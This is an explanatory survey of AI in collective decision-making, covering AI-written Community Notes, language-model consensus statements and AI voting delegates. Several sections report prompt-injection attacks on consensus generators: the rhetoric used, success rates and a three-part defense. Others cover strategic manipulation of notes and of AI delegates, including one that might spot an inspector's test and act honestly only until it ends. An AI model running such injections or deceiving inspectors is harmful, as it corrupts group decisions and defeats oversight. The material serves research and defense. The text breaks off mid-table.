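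In a field test on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that 1.12% of notes by an AI writer received "not helpful" status, compared with 4.13% of human notes. Human notes also reached "helpful" status more often (18.02%), but the comparison isn't entirely fair because AI writers tended to submit their notes later. Their notes therefore collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings.

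An AI writer can influence which notes people get to vote on, even though it can't vote for its own. In a form of strategic nomination, a manipulator could have a language model draft hundreds of versions of a misleading note, score them with a predictor like the one Selvam and colleagues built, and submit the ones with the highest predicted scores. None of these studies reports anyone doing this.

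More notes also mean more work for the volunteers who rate them. If ratings don't keep up, each note will get fewer, and Selvam and colleagues found that notes with fewer ratings tend to be easier to manipulate. X tries to save volunteers' time by using models to direct ratings toward the notes most likely to succeed.

False ratings could also affect future notes, because X uses ratings to train its own AI writer. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines another X feature, in which a language model drafts a note at a leading contributor's request and revises it using other contributors' written suggestions. The model's input also includes comments on the original post, so a manipulator could try to influence the draft without rating anything, perhaps by prompt injection.

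## Manipulating consensus statements written by language models

When a language model drafts a Community Note, people still decide whether the public sees it. In systems that give the model a larger role, participants write their opinions, and the model turns them into one statement that the whole group can accept, or a few that cover the group's main views. The model uses each opinion as evidence of what a participant wants, but the opinion is also text that the model reads, so a manipulator has two ways to influence the result.

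### From opinions to a joint statement

Google DeepMind published its Habermas Machine in 2024. It writes a single consensus statement for a small group. The trials went like this:

1. About five people each wrote a short opinion on a policy question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model read all the opinions and wrote a number of draft statements.
3. A second model predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft, based on that participant's own opinion. The system converted these predictions into rankings and combined them with the Schulze method.
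4. Participants ranked leading drafts themselves, and the winner became the group's first statement.
5. Participants criticized the statement, the system wrote revised versions, and the group voted again.

The group therefore held two elections in each round, one with predicted ballots and one with real ones.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) designed a process for larger groups that may not agree. It produces a set of statements, called a slate, in which each statement represents an equal share of the participants. The process uses two kinds of query to a language model. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. In a generative query, the model is given a group S and a number r, and should write a new statement whose r-th highest rating among the members of S is as high as possible.

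Suppose 100 people want a slate of five statements, so that each represents 20 people. The first step is to find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is greatest. The process adds this statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats with the remaining people until the slate has five statements.

Fish and colleagues proved that every group large and united enough to deserve a statement is represented on the slate. Specifically, no 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their own assigned statements below it. If there were such a group, all 20 members would still be available at the start of the first round in which the process set any of them aside, so the other statement's 20th-highest rating would reach that level. The process must therefore have found a statement that did at least as well, and everyone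 it set aside in that round must have rated that statement at or above the level. At least one of those people belongs to the group, which contradicts the assumption that every member rated their assigned statement below the level.

In an August 2024 pilot, the researchers used the process to summarize 100 US residents' opinions on abortion. They then matched each of the five statements to 20 people from a new sample of 100. Of the 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was only slightly lower, at 78, when the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write five statements from the same opinions.

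### What the guarantees take for granted

The proof assumes that the model answers every query perfectly. In tests on the abortion data, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, point out that the original guarantee breaks down when the model's answers are imperfect. They prove a weaker one that allows for limited errors. Under it, the slate cannot neglect a group that is much larger than its fair share requires and whose members would rate an alternative statement much more highly. The guarantee weakens as the model's errors grow, so it would offer little protection against an attack that makes the answers wildly wrong.

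The Habermas Machine offers weaker guarantees. Its voting rule, the Schulze method, has well-understood properties but can only choose among the drafts it receives. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) argue that both systems let the language model determine which statements are considered. The Habermas Machine applies its voting rule only after the model has finished writing, and the other system assumes that the model finds the best possible statement.

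Their alternative applies a fairness rule as the text is written, one word or piece of a word at a time. A separate language model represents each participant and estimates how likely that person would be to choose each continuation. One version draws the final statement at random, with probabilities chosen so that no group would gain by controlling its proportional share of the probability. For example, if a fifth of the participants controlled a fifth of the probability, they could not use it to make one of them better off without making another of them worse off. This guarantee holds only to the extent that the models reflect what the participants want.

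All these guarantees apply to the opinions people express, so if someone writes a false opinion, the result can be fair to a view that nobody holds. Gibbard's theorem covers written text as well as ballots, so there is no general reason to expect that people do best by writing honestly. Lederer's impossibility result on dividing seats among parties is another reason for caution, because choosing a slate of statements is a very similar problem.

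### Exaggerating an opinion

Suppose a town asks five residents how many extra hours a week its library should open. They want 0, 5, 6, 9 and 10 hours, and each prefers results closer to their own number. A language model writes three drafts, which propose the average request, an hour less and an hour more. If everyone answers honestly, the drafts propose 6, 5 and 7 hours. The 6-hour draft wins because a majority prefers it to each of the others.

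Suppose the fifth resident writes a passionate plea for 20 hours. The average rises from 6 to 8, so the drafts propose 7, 8 and 9 hours. The 7-hour draft wins with the support of the three residents who want the fewest hours. The fifth resident, who actually wants 10 hours, has moved the result one hour closer to that.

The majority would still have chosen 6 hours, but no draft proposed it. The false opinion worked by changing the options, which a voting rule takes as given. How much the resident gains depends on how the system chooses:

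| How the system chooses the hours | Fifth resident asks for 10 | Fifth resident asks for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the requests | 6 | 8 |
| Majority vote on three drafts near the average | 6 | 7 |
| Smallest disappointment for the least satisfied resident | 5 | 10 |

The last method picks the number whose greatest distance from any request is as small as possible. It gives the exaggerator exactly what they want and leaves the resident who wanted no extra hours worse off. When Blair and Larson need a single statement, they similarly look for the text that is best for the least satisfied participant.

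Fish and colleagues also maximize the lowest rating, but only within a group of people who can agree. Exaggeration is riskier under this method because it assigns statements to the most united groups first, and someone who sounds extreme may end up sharing the last statement with whoever is left.

A wider range of drafts would help the library. A draft proposing 6 hours would have won in both cases. A system could get this variety by asking the model to write drafts for different subsets of participants, or by adding participants' own statements to the vote.

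A manipulator could also exploit the critiques. The Habermas Machine's developers found that its revised statements tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. Somebody who noticed this might pose as a member of the minority when writing a critique, although nobody has shown that this would work.

In a real system, participants would find it harder to predict the effect of an exaggeration than the library example suggests, because they would not see the other opinions beforehand or know how the model would weigh a passionate plea against a calm one. But they, or an AI delegate writing the opinion for them, could test different wordings on a similar model.

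No published study appears to have measured how far exaggeration can move a consensus statement written by a language model. A simple test would generate two statements, one from a participant's honest opinion and one from an exaggerated version of it, while keeping everyone else's opinions the same, and then ask the participant which statement they prefer. For now, the concern rests on theory and on invented examples like the library.

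### Opinions that contain instructions

A language model that writes a consensus statement receives both the organizer's instructions and the participants' opinions as text, and it may mistake text submitted as an opinion for an instruction. In a prompt injection attack, a manipulator exploits this by putting instructions to the model in their submission. They don't have to pretend to hold any particular view, because the aim is to make the model stop weighing views.

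The damage depends on which step reads the injected text. In the Habermas Machine, the model that predicts rankings uses one participant's opinion at a time, so an injected instruction there would mainly distort the manipulator's own predicted ballot. The model that writes the drafts reads everyone's opinions together, so an instruction there could affect every option the group votes on. Fish and colleagues likewise identify generative queries as a target and warn that their process needs protection before anyone uses it for important decisions.

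In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) measured how well such attacks work. They used opinions from the British trials of the Habermas Machine, in which participants had preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. For 62 test questions that began with "Should", they replaced one participant's opinion with an attack and had a language model write a new statement.

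Some attacks told the model to abandon its task, while others supplied a fake finished statement and then made a new request. The attacks also used different kinds of rhetoric, including direct orders, claims that agreement was impossible, emotional appeals, and invented statistics and expert endorsements. Separate software classified each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous.

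An attack counted as successful if it changed this classification, even in a direction the attacker did not intend. The researchers kept only cases in which the original statement matched the majority's position, which left 35,521 pairs of statements, each with one produced under attack and one without. This filter excluded many cases, because 56% to 63% of statements, depending on the system, did not match the group's position even without an attack. The Habermas Machine's own statements were at the lower end of that range. A mismatch would make an attack harder to notice, though it isn't always a fault, since a good compromise may take neither side.

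### How often the attacks worked

The January 2026 version of the paper reports success rates for three small models: Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model. LLaMA's rates were between about 26% and 39% on most policy topics. Across the models, direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible succeeded 35–52% of the time, while emotional appeals and invented statistics succeeded 25–32% of the time.

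Most of the less successful attacks both exaggerated an opinion and told the model what its statement should conclude. They therefore can't show what a passionate or misleading opinion would achieve on its own.

Political parties took no part in the trials. To find out who would benefit from an attack, Gudiño and colleagues compared the statements with the positions in 15 British parties' 2024 manifestos. Attacks were more successful when they favored conservative and unionist parties:

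| Model | Parties with the highest success rates | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 41% to nearly 80% (Reform UK, the Conservatives and unionist parties) | Generally below 27% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Above 40% (Reform UK and two unionist parties) | Lower |
| Apertus 8B | 30–50% (conservative and unionist parties) | Below 25% |

The gap between parties may partly reflect where the participants stood, so it doesn't establish that the models are easier to persuade of conservative views. A party gains from an attack only if the original statement did not already match its position. For example, 14 of the 15 parties supported more funding for public education. If the participants did too, only Reform UK, which opposed it, could gain from changing the result.

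The success rates also include some changes that an ordinary opinion could have caused. If a group is split three to two and an attack replaces one of the three, the original majority is gone whether or not the model obeys the attack, and an honest opinion for the other side would have reversed it. To isolate the effect of the injected instruction, we would need to compare each attack with an ordinary opinion that took the same side.

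Larger groups reduce this problem, because one opinion rarely decides the majority. Gudiño and colleagues repeated the experiment with comments by Swiss parliamentary candidates, in groups of 5 to 40. Some attacks still succeeded in groups of more than 30, which suggests that one participant can sometimes have far more influence than one vote would give them.

### A defense that turns opinions back into votes

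The researchers then built a three-part defense. In the first part, a language model called GPT-OSS-SafeGuard checked each text against written rules, and the system deleted any text the model flagged. The model flagged 99.31% of 10,926 attack texts and none of 753 genuine opinions.

The attack texts behind these impressive figures were variations on a few dozen templates, so they don't represent thousands of independent attempts to fool the detector. The rules also barred participants from mentioning AI, so attacks could be harder to separate from honest opinions in a discussion of AI policy.

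Second, the system reduced each remaining opinion to a label (agree, disagree or ambiguous) and a short list of reasons. A separate model wrote the reasons, so the participant's exact words never reached the model that drafted the statement. Third, the researchers trained the drafting model to count the labels and follow the majority. They rewarded it when the statement it wrote under attack resembled the one it would have written without the attack.

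| Defense, tested on LLaMA 3.1 8B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detection and structured opinions | 1.8–11.8% |
| The same, with further training | 0–1.9% |
| Training on the original texts instead | 3.2–23% across parties; 2.2–44% across topics |

The full defense had little effect when there was no attack, changing the position of between 1.2% and 3.7% of statements.

It should also make some kinds of exaggeration pointless, because a participant who supports a proposal gets only one "agree" label, however extreme their opinion. But it does this by replacing much of the compromise with a majority vote. In the library example, a label could record whether somebody wants longer hours, but not how many extra hours they want. The list of reasons could restore some of that detail, but Gudiño and colleagues acknowledge that it may also lose nuance, introduce errors or let an attack through.

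The low success rates exclude ambiguous statements, whereas the rates before the defense included them, so comparing the two directly would exaggerate the improvement. When the researchers included ambiguous statements, attacks on the defended system succeeded much more often. They explain that small changes can easily tip an uncertain case, but evenly divided groups are also the ones that most need a consensus statement.

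The experiments did not include adaptive attacks, in which an attacker who knows how the detector works designs text to get past it. They also did not include apparently nonsensical strings that software can optimize to control a model. None of the three models was large, while the Habermas Machine used a model with 70 billion parameters. The results therefore don't show how often an attack would succeed against a leading model in 2026, with or without the defense.

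The experiments also tested only the step that writes a statement. In the full Habermas Machine, participants could vote against a draft that an attack had distorted, if the model had also produced a better one. Gudiño and colleagues suggest strengthening this protection by writing statements for small groups first, then combining them, so that an attack initially reaches fewer people's opinions. Fish and colleagues already do something similar by generating candidate statements from several clusters of participants and keeping the one with the best predicted ratings.

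Fish and colleagues also propose a final check in which all participants vote on the slate alongside statements written by other participants. They would adopt the slate only if the votes on those statements didn't show that it had ignored a large enough group. This would catch some failures regardless of how the model had been attacked, but it depends on honest votes. With 100 participants and a slate of five statements, 20 people could block a fair slate by giving all five low ratings and one of their own statements a high rating.

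## Whether an AI delegate should vote honestly or strategically

Participants in a consensus system still have to write an opinion and rank the drafts. Several writers want to give that work to AI delegates too, so that citizens could take part in far more decisions than they have time for. Someone then has to decide whether a delegate should report its owner's true preferences or cast whatever ballot gets its owner the best result.

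### The case for voting by delegate

Only 8% of eligible residents voted online on plans to renovate one of Madrid's main squares. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, suggests that the effort of casting a single vote can outweigh what people expect to gain from it. He proposes "voting avatars" that would do most of people's voting for them. In a short story, he imagines a citizen called Sylvia whose avatar has learned her views from her emails, her conversations and the votes she casts herself every month. It votes for her every day unless she intervenes, and they discuss its mistakes. The avatar also has a "strategic voting" button, which Sylvia leaves unchecked, "like most of her friends claim to do".

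César Hidalgo proposed a similar idea, augmented democracy, in 2018. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) explains that parties offer policies in bundles, which keeps the number of choices manageable. But someone who likes one party's tax plan and another's school plan can't vote for both. If software agents studied each proposal for them, people could express a preference on every policy separately.

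In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for AI proxies. Most ballot measures offer only yes or no, so a popular idea can fail because of its wording, and its supporters may wait years to try again. Proxies could choose from a detailed menu of options at any time and ask their owners when unsure. Schneier and Sanders also hope proxies would make participation more equal, since less affluent people vote less often. They worry most that people who let proxies argue for them may stop forming their own convictions.

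*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent that reads each bill and votes on it, with as much freedom as its owner allows. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer. A client expects a lawyer to get the best settlement available, and not to open negotiations by revealing the lowest acceptable offer. But Lavi also describes the agents as voting according to their owners' preferences, which sounds more like honest reporting. Of these writers, only Grandi treats strategic voting as a setting that someone has to choose.

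In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) oppose using such systems for binding decisions. They think AI can help people find common ground and reflect on what they want, but they point out that preferences depend partly on the setting in which people are asked about them. If so, even an honest delegate reports preferences that its own questions helped create. Delegates would also have less reason to vote strategically if the vote were only advisory, though they would still have some if politicians acted on the results.

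### What counts as a faithful delegate

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues formally define a good representative. They trained language models to stand in for members of small British groups who wrote opinions on a political question and then criticized a draft consensus statement.

They first considered requiring a delegate to be a clone, which would write each possible text with the same probability as its owner in every situation. As a test, this is too strict in one way, because differences of style may have no effect on the result. It is too lax in another, because small differences can add up over several rounds. They therefore compare the results of the whole process. Their measure is the largest gap, over a range of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes, between

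E[value of the outcome when the people take part] and E[value of the outcome when their delegates take part],

where E stands for the expected value. If the gap is zero, the delegates represent the people perfectly.

This definition compares what a delegate does with what the voter would have done, which may differ from what the voter prefers. In the five-voter Borda election, b wins if everyone is honest, but any one of the three voters who rank the options a, b, c can make a win by reporting a, c, b. If that voter would have cast the false ballot in person, an honest delegate is unfaithful, because it lets b win. If the voter would have been honest, a delegate that reports a, c, b is unfaithful, even though it makes the voter's favorite win. If the voter would have tried to vote tactically and done it badly, a faithful delegate has to produce the same bad result.

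Reproducing mistakes makes sense for one of the uses Jarrett and colleagues have in mind, simulating a group to test a decision procedure before real people use it. It makes less sense for someone who wants help voting. The definition also doesn't specify what the absent person would have known. A voter who never reads polls might have voted honestly only because they didn't notice the opportunity to lie, but their delegate may notice it at once.

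In a large election, a single delegate can meet the definition almost regardless of how it votes. One ballot in a million almost never changes the result, so even a delegate that voted for its owner's least favorite option would nearly always produce the same outcome as its owner. The test is harder to pass when delegates replace all the voters at once, but delegates that swapped ballots with each other would still pass under any rule that treats voters alike. A test based on outcomes suits groups of three to five, like those in the experiment, better than it suits a national vote.

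### Being honest with a strategic delegate

An appealing compromise is to let people be honest with their delegates while the delegates strategize for them. Cranor (1996) described such a system, declared-strategy voting, in her dissertation of the same name. Voters state their preferences, and a program predicts the result, casts the most effective ballot for each voter, and updates its prediction, repeating until the prediction stops changing. Cranor argues that this lets people express sincere preferences without making their votes less effective.

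A result called the revelation principle supports the idea. Suppose each voter has a plan that specifies a ballot for every ranking they might hold, and nobody expects to gain by departing from their plan while the others follow theirs. If a mediator then collects everyone's rankings and carries out the plans, you can't expect to gain by lying to it when the others are honest. A lie would only make the mediator cast a different ballot for you. You could have cast that ballot yourself under the original rule, and by assumption you wouldn't have expected to gain from it.

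Under the principle, a voter's plan is best only on average, given what the voter believes about other people's rankings, so lying to the mediator can still help in particular cases or when those beliefs are wrong. The proof also holds only if the lie changes just the liar's own ballot. If delegates respond to each other, as in Cranor's system, a lie can change other people's ballots.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out any design that avoids these problems completely. Let R be the list of rankings that people give their delegates, Dᵢ(R) the ballot that person i's delegate casts, and F the voting rule. Together they form one larger rule:

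G(R) = F(D₁(R), …, Dₙ(R)).

If G always returns one option without using chance, it is a voting rule. So if at least three options can win and no owner is a dictator, some owner can sometimes gain by giving their delegate a false ranking. This holds however clever the delegates are and however much they negotiate.

This can happen in a four-voter example from Slinko and White if we give each voter a delegate. The election uses plurality voting, with ties broken alphabetically.

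| Voter | True ranking |
|---|---|
| Ann | a, b, c |
| Ben | b, a, c |
| Cara | c, a, b |
| Dan | c, b, a |

The delegates start with honest votes, which would elect c. They then take turns in the order listed, and each changes its vote whenever this gets its owner a better result according to the ranking it received.

| What Ann tells her delegate | What the delegates do | Winner |
|---|---|---|
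| a, b, c (true) | Ann's delegate switches to b | b |
| a, c, b (false) | Ann's delegate stays with a, and Ben's switches to a | a |

Ann can stop her delegate from compromising by pretending to like b least, so Ben's delegate has to compromise instead. Letting Ben's delegate go first would only give Ben the same opportunity. If both lied this way, neither delegate would compromise and c would win, the worst result for both.

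Electowiki's *Declared strategy voting*, an entry on a reference site about voting methods, agrees that Gibbard's theorem prevents these systems from removing strategy completely. But it says they tend to resist strategy better than the rules they build on. That is plausible, because Ann has to predict how the delegates will react as well as how people want to vote. A delegate that learns from years of emails would also be harder to fool than one that asks for a ranking. But Sylvia corrected her avatar's position on immigration in a five-minute conversation, and she could have misled it just as quickly.

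### Why "get me the best result" is an incomplete instruction

Even an owner who tells the delegate the truth has to tell it more than a ranking. Take the delegate of one of the three voters who rank a, b, c in the five-voter election. Its best ballot depends on what the other four delegates do:

| The other four delegates | Winner if this delegate reports a, b, c | Winner if it reports a, c, b |
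|---|---|---|
| All honest | b | a |
| Two report a, c, b and two report c, b, a | a | c |

Like the voter in the eight-voter election, the delegate has to judge which case is more likely, but it also has to guess how the other delegates work.

It also needs to know how strongly its owner feels. Suppose the owner values a at 1, b at v and c at 0, and the delegate thinks the first case has probability p and the second 1 − p. Honesty is worth pv + (1 − p) on average, and the lie is worth p. The lie is better only if

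p > 1 / (2 − v).

An owner who values b at 0.5 should want the delegate to lie if it is more than 67% sure that the others are honest. For an owner who values b at 0.9, the threshold is 91%. Two people with the same ranking and the same information can therefore need different ballots, and a delegate that has only the ranking can't tell which ballot its owner needs.

### When every delegate has the same idea

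The second case in that table can arise from ordinary strategic voting. One false ballot is enough to elect a, but all three delegates representing a's supporters may notice this and cast one. The table below shows each option's Borda score and the winner, depending on how many of the three report a, c, b and how the other two delegates respond.

| Number reporting a, c, b | Other two report b, c, a (honest) | Other two report c, b, a |
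|---|---|---|
| 0 | a 6, b 7, c 2: b wins | a 6, b 5, c 4: a wins |
| 1 | a 6, b 6, c 3: a wins | a 6, b 4, c 5: a wins |
| 2 | a 6, b 5, c 4: a wins | a 6, b 3, c 6: a wins |
| 3 | a 6, b 4, c 5: a wins | a 6, b 2, c 7: c wins |

In the bottom row, c wins even though all five voters prefer b to it, which is the same bad result as in the first section. The reply works only because all three lied. If only one or two had lied, a would still have won.

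The original lie was safe in Slinko and White's sense, because *a* wins whether one, two or all three of the like-minded delegates tell it. But their definition assumes that everyone with different preferences votes sincerely. If delegates on both sides vote strategically, a safe lie can still produce the liar's worst result.

Some lies can backfire even if no other voters respond to them. Slinko and White describe a Borda election with 94 voters in which the honest scores are 96 for A, 99 for B and 87 for C. Seventeen voters rank the options A, B, C. If between four and eight of them report A, C, B, then A wins. If ten or more do, C wins, which is the result all seventeen like least. Their delegates therefore have to agree on who will lie. If each one independently lied with a probability of 35%, they would elect A about 80% of the time and C about 4% of the time. A company that ran all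 seventeen delegates could choose exactly six to lie.

Letting delegates revise their ballots one at a time can prevent this kind of overshooting. In the five-voter election, a wins as soon as one delegate lies, and the process stops there because no other delegate can then improve its owner's result. Even after the second group's reply, any one of the three delegates who lied could make a win again by switching back to an honest ballot. The bad outcome occurs only if all the delegates commit to their ballots without seeing the others'.

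### Does universal strategizing make people worse off?

Researchers call this process of repeated revision iterative voting. Everyone starts with an honest ballot, and voters then take turns switching to whatever ballot gives them the best immediate result, until nobody can improve. Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), in *How Bad is Selfish Voting?*, compared the final winner with the honest one, using each option's score on honest ballots as a measure of its quality. Their results depend heavily on the rule:

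- **Plurality.** The final winner has at most one fewer sincere first-choice vote than the honest winner. Each switch adds a vote to an option that was already tied or one vote behind, so an option that starts two votes behind can never win.
- **Veto.** Each voter rejects one option, and the option with the fewest rejections wins. With three options the loss is again at most one point. With four or more, the honest winner's score can be many times the final winner's, and this ratio can grow with the number of options.
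- **Borda count.** The ratio can grow in proportion to the number of voters, so the final winner can be a very poor choice.

Measuring quality by first choices alone flatters plurality, because it ignores how much everyone else dislikes the winner. Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, allowed second and later choices to matter too, and found that the worst-case total loss under plurality then grows in proportion to the number of voters. Their construction gives this example with 98 voters:

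| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 33 | a, c, b |
| 33 | b, a, c |
| 15 | c, a, b |
| 17 | c, b, a |

When everyone votes honestly, a and b tie at 33 votes each, and a wins the alphabetical tie-break. Supporters of c then start switching, some to a and some to b, until b wins. Voters prefer b to a by 50 to 48, but a's supporters rank b last, while b's supporters rank a second. If we treat Borda points as units of benefit, the average benefit per voter falls from 1.16 under a to 0.85 under b.

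Kavner and Xia also found that iterative voting raises total welfare on average if every ranking is equally likely. When two options are nearly tied, supporters of the others switch to whichever of the two they prefer, so the one most voters prefer wins. A majority's preference between two options is usually a better guide to welfare than an arbitrary tie-break, though the 98-voter election is an exception.

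Real preferences are not spread evenly over all rankings, so Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, examined a family of electorates in which the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a are equally common and everyone else ranks c first. When the number of voters is large and even, strategizing lowers average welfare if a voter has more than a 40% chance of holding each of those two rankings, and raises it if the chance is lower. When the number is odd, strategizing raises average welfare whatever the chance. Kavner and Xia add that simulations and experiments with people have been inconclusive.

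A result that can change direction when one voter is added is a poor basis for policy. The average effects are also small. In both papers, the expected change in total welfare stays roughly constant as the electorate grows, so the change per person shrinks toward zero. Under plurality, then, average welfare gives little reason to ban or encourage strategic delegates. The case against them is stronger under the Borda count, and stronger still if they all vote at once, because these studies assume that voters can see and respond to each other's changes.

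### Requiring delegates to be honest

Requiring every delegate to report its owner's stated preferences unchanged would leave the group's voting rule as it was. The results would be easier to interpret, and any false ballot would be one the owner had chosen. But owners could still give their delegates a false ranking, and could ask another AI system which one to give. The requirement would mainly affect owners who would never bother to work out a false ballot themselves but might accept one from software that offered it.

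Enforcing honest voting would be difficult, because an inspector couldn't tell from the ballot a, c, b whether it was sincere and would have to examine the delegate itself. In Grandi's story, a central authority already authenticates every avatar to vote, and it could also refuse to certify any that strategize. An inspector could test a delegate by running it twice, with the same information about its owner but different opinion polls. A ballot that changed with the polls would be suspicious.

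That test could also fail honest delegates. Sylvia's avatar consults influential avatars and follows public debates, so other people's opinions can affect what it concludes she would want, just as they might affect Sylvia herself. A strategic delegate might also recognize the test and behave honestly until it ended. The inspector would also need access to what the delegate knows about its owner. Lavi argues that people now care less about keeping their politics private, but Grandi points out that data about voters' views and votes could help someone buy votes.

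Partial enforcement of honest voting may be worse than none for the people who comply. In the five-voter election, b would win if everyone were honest, but it loses if a's supporters use strategic delegates while b's supporters use honest ones.

### Letting every delegate strategize

Giving everyone a strategic delegate would remove the advantage that skilled voters have over unskilled ones, which was one of Cranor's aims. It could also give an advantage to people with better agents. In *Social Rankings in Human-Computer Committees*, a study with hundreds of participants, Bitan, Gal and colleagues (2013) designed a voting agent that outperformed the other voters in committees of people and computer agents. Schneier and Sanders expect proxies to make politics more equal only if everyone has equal access to one.

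Equal access to software may not be enough, because a company with many customers knows more about the other ballots. It could also coordinate its customers' ballots, as in the 94-voter election. Control over timing can matter too. Kavner and Xia mention a virtual assistant that tells people when to change their votes. In one of their nine-voter examples, three options tie when everyone votes honestly, and the order in which voters switch decides which of two options wins.

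A single public system that voted for everyone would remove these differences. But it would then be part of the voting rule, and the group should judge it as part of that rule. According to Electowiki, moving an option up on a ballot can make it lose under most versions of declared-strategy voting based on plurality, which cannot happen under plurality itself. A group that wants a rule that resists strategy could more simply adopt instant-runoff voting. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) found it the least vulnerable of eight rules in computer simulations.

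Strategic ballots also hide how much support each option has. The organizers could publish the result along with the preferences people gave their delegates, but people would then have another reason to misstate those preferences.

### Rules that leave delegates nothing to decide

Under a strategyproof rule, honest and strategic delegates should cast the same ballot, and nobody has a reason to lie to their delegate, whichever kind it is. The organizers don't need to check whether delegates are honest, and a better delegate can help its owner only by understanding the owner's preferences better.

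Some of the proposed uses fit such a rule. Lavi's agents would vote for or against each bill, and majority voting between two options is strategyproof. Taking the median is also strategyproof for a budget or an age limit if people always prefer results closer to their ideal. But a delegate that looks beyond a single vote may still have a reason to misreport. It might vote against a bill its owner likes to get a better version later, or trade support on one bill for support on another.

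Schneier and Sanders want proxies partly because yes-or-no ballots are so limiting. A detailed menu of policies would let people say more about what they want, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies once there are three possible results. Keeping to two options avoids that problem but leaves a lot of power with whoever writes the question and decides the order of the votes.

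## Delegates that misrepresent, vote alike or are duplicated

Even when voters can't gain by misreporting their preferences, a delegate still has to work out what its owner wants. If it gets this wrong, it casts an inaccurate ballot although nobody has lied. A few unrelated mistakes may not matter much, but thousands of delegates making the same mistake can change a result. Accurate delegates can also distort a vote if one owner secretly runs ten of them.

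### How well models predict people's choices

In an experiment first published in 2024, Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors tested whether language models could predict political choices during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website called Brazucracia, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programs of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained each model on data from half of the volunteers. They then gave it the other volunteers' traits, such as age, education and political views, and had it predict their choices.

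The most accurate model, LLaMA-2 7B, got 77% of the choices right, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually also did better than assuming that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so that this assumption was no help, the models were right 65–77% of the time.

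These models are old, and they had only a few facts about each person. A delegate given its owner's opinions should do better. GPT-4o scored higher in the abortion study by Fish and colleagues, where it had people's written views, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Neither study shows how accurate a leading 2026 model would be.

Individual mistakes can partly cancel out. Choices from a random 5% of the Brazilian volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised the share explained to about 75%.

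But mistakes cancel out only if they don't favor one side. All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than conservatives' and centrists' choices, and college graduates' choices more accurately than other people's, even after the researchers balanced the groups in the training data. Suppose 52 people prefer option a and 48 prefer b. If delegates are right about 75% of the people on each side, a still wins on average, by 51 votes to 49. If they are right about 70% of a's supporters and 80% of b's, b wins by 54 to 46.

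Some tests of delegates don't measure how faithfully they represent their owners. *DAO-AI* (2025) describes an agent that voted on 3,382 past proposals from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which manage shared money or software through votes recorded on a blockchain. The agent's vote matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. On a second measure of agreement, their scores were almost equal, at 0.912 and 0.908. An agent that always voted for the winning side would score perfectly on the first measure but misrepresent every owner who wanted the other side to win.

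### Ballots that change with the layout

A delegate's vote may also depend on details that its owner would ignore. For *LLM Voting* (2024), Yang, Dailisan and colleagues repeated a budgeting exercise in which 180 students had chosen among 24 projects for Zurich. They gave GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B the same list and instructions, then changed the layout.

When researchers reversed the list of projects, LLaMA-2's new collective ranking had a correlation of −0.2 with its old one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact opposite. Reversing the list affected GPT-4 Turbo less, but some of its lowest-ranked projects moved up when the researchers left the projects in place and reversed only their identification numbers. The models gave convincing reasons for their individual votes, so a delegate's owner who read only those reasons would not have noticed the problem.

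The type of ballot also affected the results, more for the language models than for the students. Yang and colleagues compared the results when voters approved projects, ranked them or divided points among them. The average correlation between the results was 0.81 for students, 0.71 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.45 for LLaMA-2.

Describing each student's interests to the models made their votes more accurate, but only about two of GPT-4 Turbo's five choices matched the student's. The model also exaggerated those interests. Students gave nearly half of their votes to projects in their own district or favorite category, and the model gave such projects even more. A delegate like this would make the person it represents look more self-interested than they are.

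Newer models may be less sensitive to layout, but organizers can check by giving delegates the same ballot in different layouts. They could also shuffle and renumber the options for each delegate, so that layout effects don't consistently favor the same option.

### Agents that sound alike

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied delegates on a public website they had built. Each user has an agent that interviews them and keeps notes. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through open discussions and joins those for which it judges its notes good enough. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed consensus statements and can add one of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement. Users may not know about most of the discussions their agents join.

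By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The researchers used software to represent the meaning of each opinion as a list of numbers, then scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
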